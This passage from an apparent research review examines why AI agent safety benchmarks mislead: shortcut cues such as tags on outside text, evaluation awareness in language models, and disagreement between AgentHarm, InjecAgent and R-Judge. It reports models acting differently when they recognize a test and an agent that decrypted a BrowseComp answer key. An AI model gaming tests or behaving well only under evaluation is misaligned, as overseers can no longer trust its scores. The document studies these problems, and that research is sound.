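In the AgentDojo steps, the tags appear in the history of every unsafe step and 37% of the safe ones, so a tag is 1 / 0.37 = 2.7 times as likely to precede an unsafe step as a safe one. Finding a tag raises the probability of an unsafe step from 29% to 52%. Now suppose a company's software tags all outside text, so that a tag precedes every unsafe step and 80% of safe ones, and one step in a hundred is unsafe. The ratio falls to 1.25, and finding a tag raises the probability only from 1% to about 1.2%. A guard that blocked tagged steps because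 most of them were unsafe in AgentDojo would be wrong here almost every time.

Researchers also can't identify the legitimate cues by keeping those that hold in every domain, the idea behind methods such as invariant risk minimization. Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters in the LinuxArena records and tested it on each of ten held-out environments. It separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of at least 0.90 in all ten. They attribute this to differences in how the records were collected, although some of the text may also reveal real attacks. Conversely, the tool an agent calls is plainly relevant to safety, yet the lookup table of AgentDojo tools failed in new environments.

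For an agent, deleting every feature that predicts the label could remove information it needs to act safely. A better test would include harmless instructions in marked text, which the agent may need to use, and attackers' instructions without the usual mark, which it should still resist.

### Agents that recognize a test

A language model can, at least in principle, recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior for that reason, which the earlier inference models and image classifiers could not do. This recognition is usually called evaluation awareness. It doesn't imply a change in behavior, because a model could recognize every test and act exactly as it would elsewhere.

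*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) repeated the test on 37 open-weight models with 500 of the chat transcripts, and 24 of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819 that the 2026 paper cites from the earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

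Part of this recognition was a shortcut, since evaluations often look like benchmark questions and a model can identify them by their format. Nayan and colleagues ran another test with 5,733 prompts that combined benchmark and casual formats with evaluation and deployment purposes. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. "Awareness" is therefore a doubtful word for what many of the models were doing. Even so, a model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark will have a misleading score, whether or not it has recognized a test.

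#### What models write about being tested

Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this method can miss it. Heidari and colleagues found that simple probes of the internal activity of six open-weight models could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a language model used as a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

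That figure depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Heidari and colleagues told the judge to score answers from 0 to 3 and to choose the lower category when in doubt. On that scale, it gave a score above zero to about 3–6% of answers from the Olmo 3 versions trained beyond the base model. When it rescored the answers from 0 to 100, that share rose to roughly 57–67%. Counts of stated awareness from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

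A model can also behave differently in tests when its reasoning doesn't mention them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. A gap of 7.0 points in the use of type hints remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that the behavior is possible but not that it is common.

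#### Whether recognition changes conduct

The framing of a prompt can change a model's behavior. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models were careful only because they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should not have had a similar effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models refused because they recognized a test.

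Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They found neurons whose activity differs between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held those neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. On AgentHarm, holding 1,000 neurons fixed greatly reduced mentions of a test but hardly changed how often the model refused. Refusals fell when they held more neurons fixed.

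SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, was used to find out why refusals fell. Even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, holding 30,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons fixed gave 54.5%. The drop in mentions of a test explained only 4–10% of the overall fall, with uncertainty ranges that include zero. About half came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit for the effect of the model's unstated awareness of being tested.

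This matters for other experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested and then find worse behavior. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of a test and increased misaligned behavior. The result is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognizes a test, but the suppressed features might also support safe behavior directly, as the neurons in QwQ-32B did.

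Other findings are mixed. According to Heidari and colleagues' review, Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on the behavior of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test reduced covert actions.

Recognizing a test can also be associated with less refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on the 55 safety prompts that had produced the most awareness. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its ability than when it described a test of its limits. A researcher who knows only that a model recognized a test therefore can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

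An agent can do more than adjust its answers. Heidari and colleagues cite a report that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers through legitimate searches, worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and tried 16 more times across 1,266 problems. BrowseComp tests web research rather than safety, but evaluators never had to guard against this behavior in image classifiers.

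An agent's ability to recognize tests strengthens the lesson from the earlier classifiers, because the usual checks can't expose it. If every scenario in a benchmark looks like a test, the scenarios in a held-out domain will too. Suppose an agent recognizes 70% of tests and acts unsafely in 2% of those, but in 20% of real tasks and unrecognized tests. Every domain will then show an unsafe rate of about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, and the agreement between domains will make that figure look reliable. More plausible scenarios may help. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never said they were being tested in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and that whether they said so depended on how plausible the task itself was.

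### Benchmarks that measure different kinds of safety

Two tests of whether a photograph shows a cow measure the same thing, so a drop in score between them needs an explanation. There is no such agreement on what a test of agent safety should measure. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge stored records, InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists injected instructions, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on all three. The table shows five of them, with ranks calculated from the published scores. Higher is safer in every column.

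| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, safe records judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.40 (15th) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.97 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 (16th) | 0.89 (4th) | 0.61 (joint 11th) |

Model rankings held when researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, but the task had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues expected these benchmarks to disagree and don't regard the disagreement as a fault in any of them. Some of the disagreement may be measurement error, since they ran each model once per benchmark and InjecAgent's score covers only valid outputs, which made up between 39% and 100% of attempts, depending on the model.

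Two tests that measure much the same thing, compliance with harmful requests, agreed more closely. AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of +0.72 with safety under jailbreak prompts, after an adjustment for general knowledge. The estimate comes from 19 models, and resampling model developers gives a 95% range of +0.17 to +0.97.

Comparing too few models can also produce a misleading pattern. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off in which models that did well on AgentHarm wrongly flagged more of R-Judge's safe records (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the standard deviation of their correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18, so −0.64 is unremarkable for seven. About a quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5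 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 isn't stable either, since leaving out one developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

A model's judgment and its actions can also diverge within a single scenario. *SameFact* (2026) changes one safety-relevant fact while keeping the task, earlier observations and proposed action the same, and finds that the change can affect a model's judgment and its actions differently. SEAM's agents often identified a harm when asked about it and then carried it out. A good score on R-Judge is therefore a poor substitute for testing how an agent acts, even if no cue inflated the score.

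A guard trained on one dataset may do badly on a held-out benchmark because it relied on a shortcut, or because it learned a definition of "unsafe" that the benchmark doesn't share. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to get new scenarios from a different generator or group of people while keeping the definition and labeling rules fixed.

### Do the precedents mislead, or understate the problem?

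One argument against applying these precedents to agents is that models learn shortcuts from training data, and many tested agents never trained on the benchmark. Recognizing an attack also doesn't complete a task in AgentDojo, where the agent still has to do the user's work. Some of the features that predict labels are ones a careful agent should use, so removing them could make a test less realistic and penalize good judgment. If agents rank differently on another benchmark, that benchmark may only be measuring something else. Even among guards, where the analogy is closest, paired edits had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost none on GPT-5.6 Luna. On this view, researchers who apply the old remedies could damage sound benchmarks to fix a fault they have not shown to exist.

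The precedents may understate the problem for agents. Zech and colleagues could test their pneumonia network on data from Indiana and see its score fall. A safety benchmark contains no examples of ordinary use, so it can't show whether an agent behaves well only in tests. Like the empty cells in the COVID-19 data, these missing examples can't be supplied by adding more tests. Greater capability may also make the problem worse. Better image classifiers usually did better on new photographs too, but a more capable agent may be better at recognizing a test and finding out how it is scored. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3 mentioned being in a test substantially more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than after the earlier stages of training.

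The argument that the precedents mislead is more convincing for agents without safety training and for cues to individual labels. It is much less convincing for agents that have had safety training on generated data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's reassuring results on guards can't settle the matter because they didn't test agents carrying out tasks. As the opposing argument holds, a benchmark alone can't rule out that an agent behaves differently when tested, but the size of this effect remains uncertain. The most direct evidence would come from comparing an agent's behavior in tests with its behavior on matched tasks in ordinary use.
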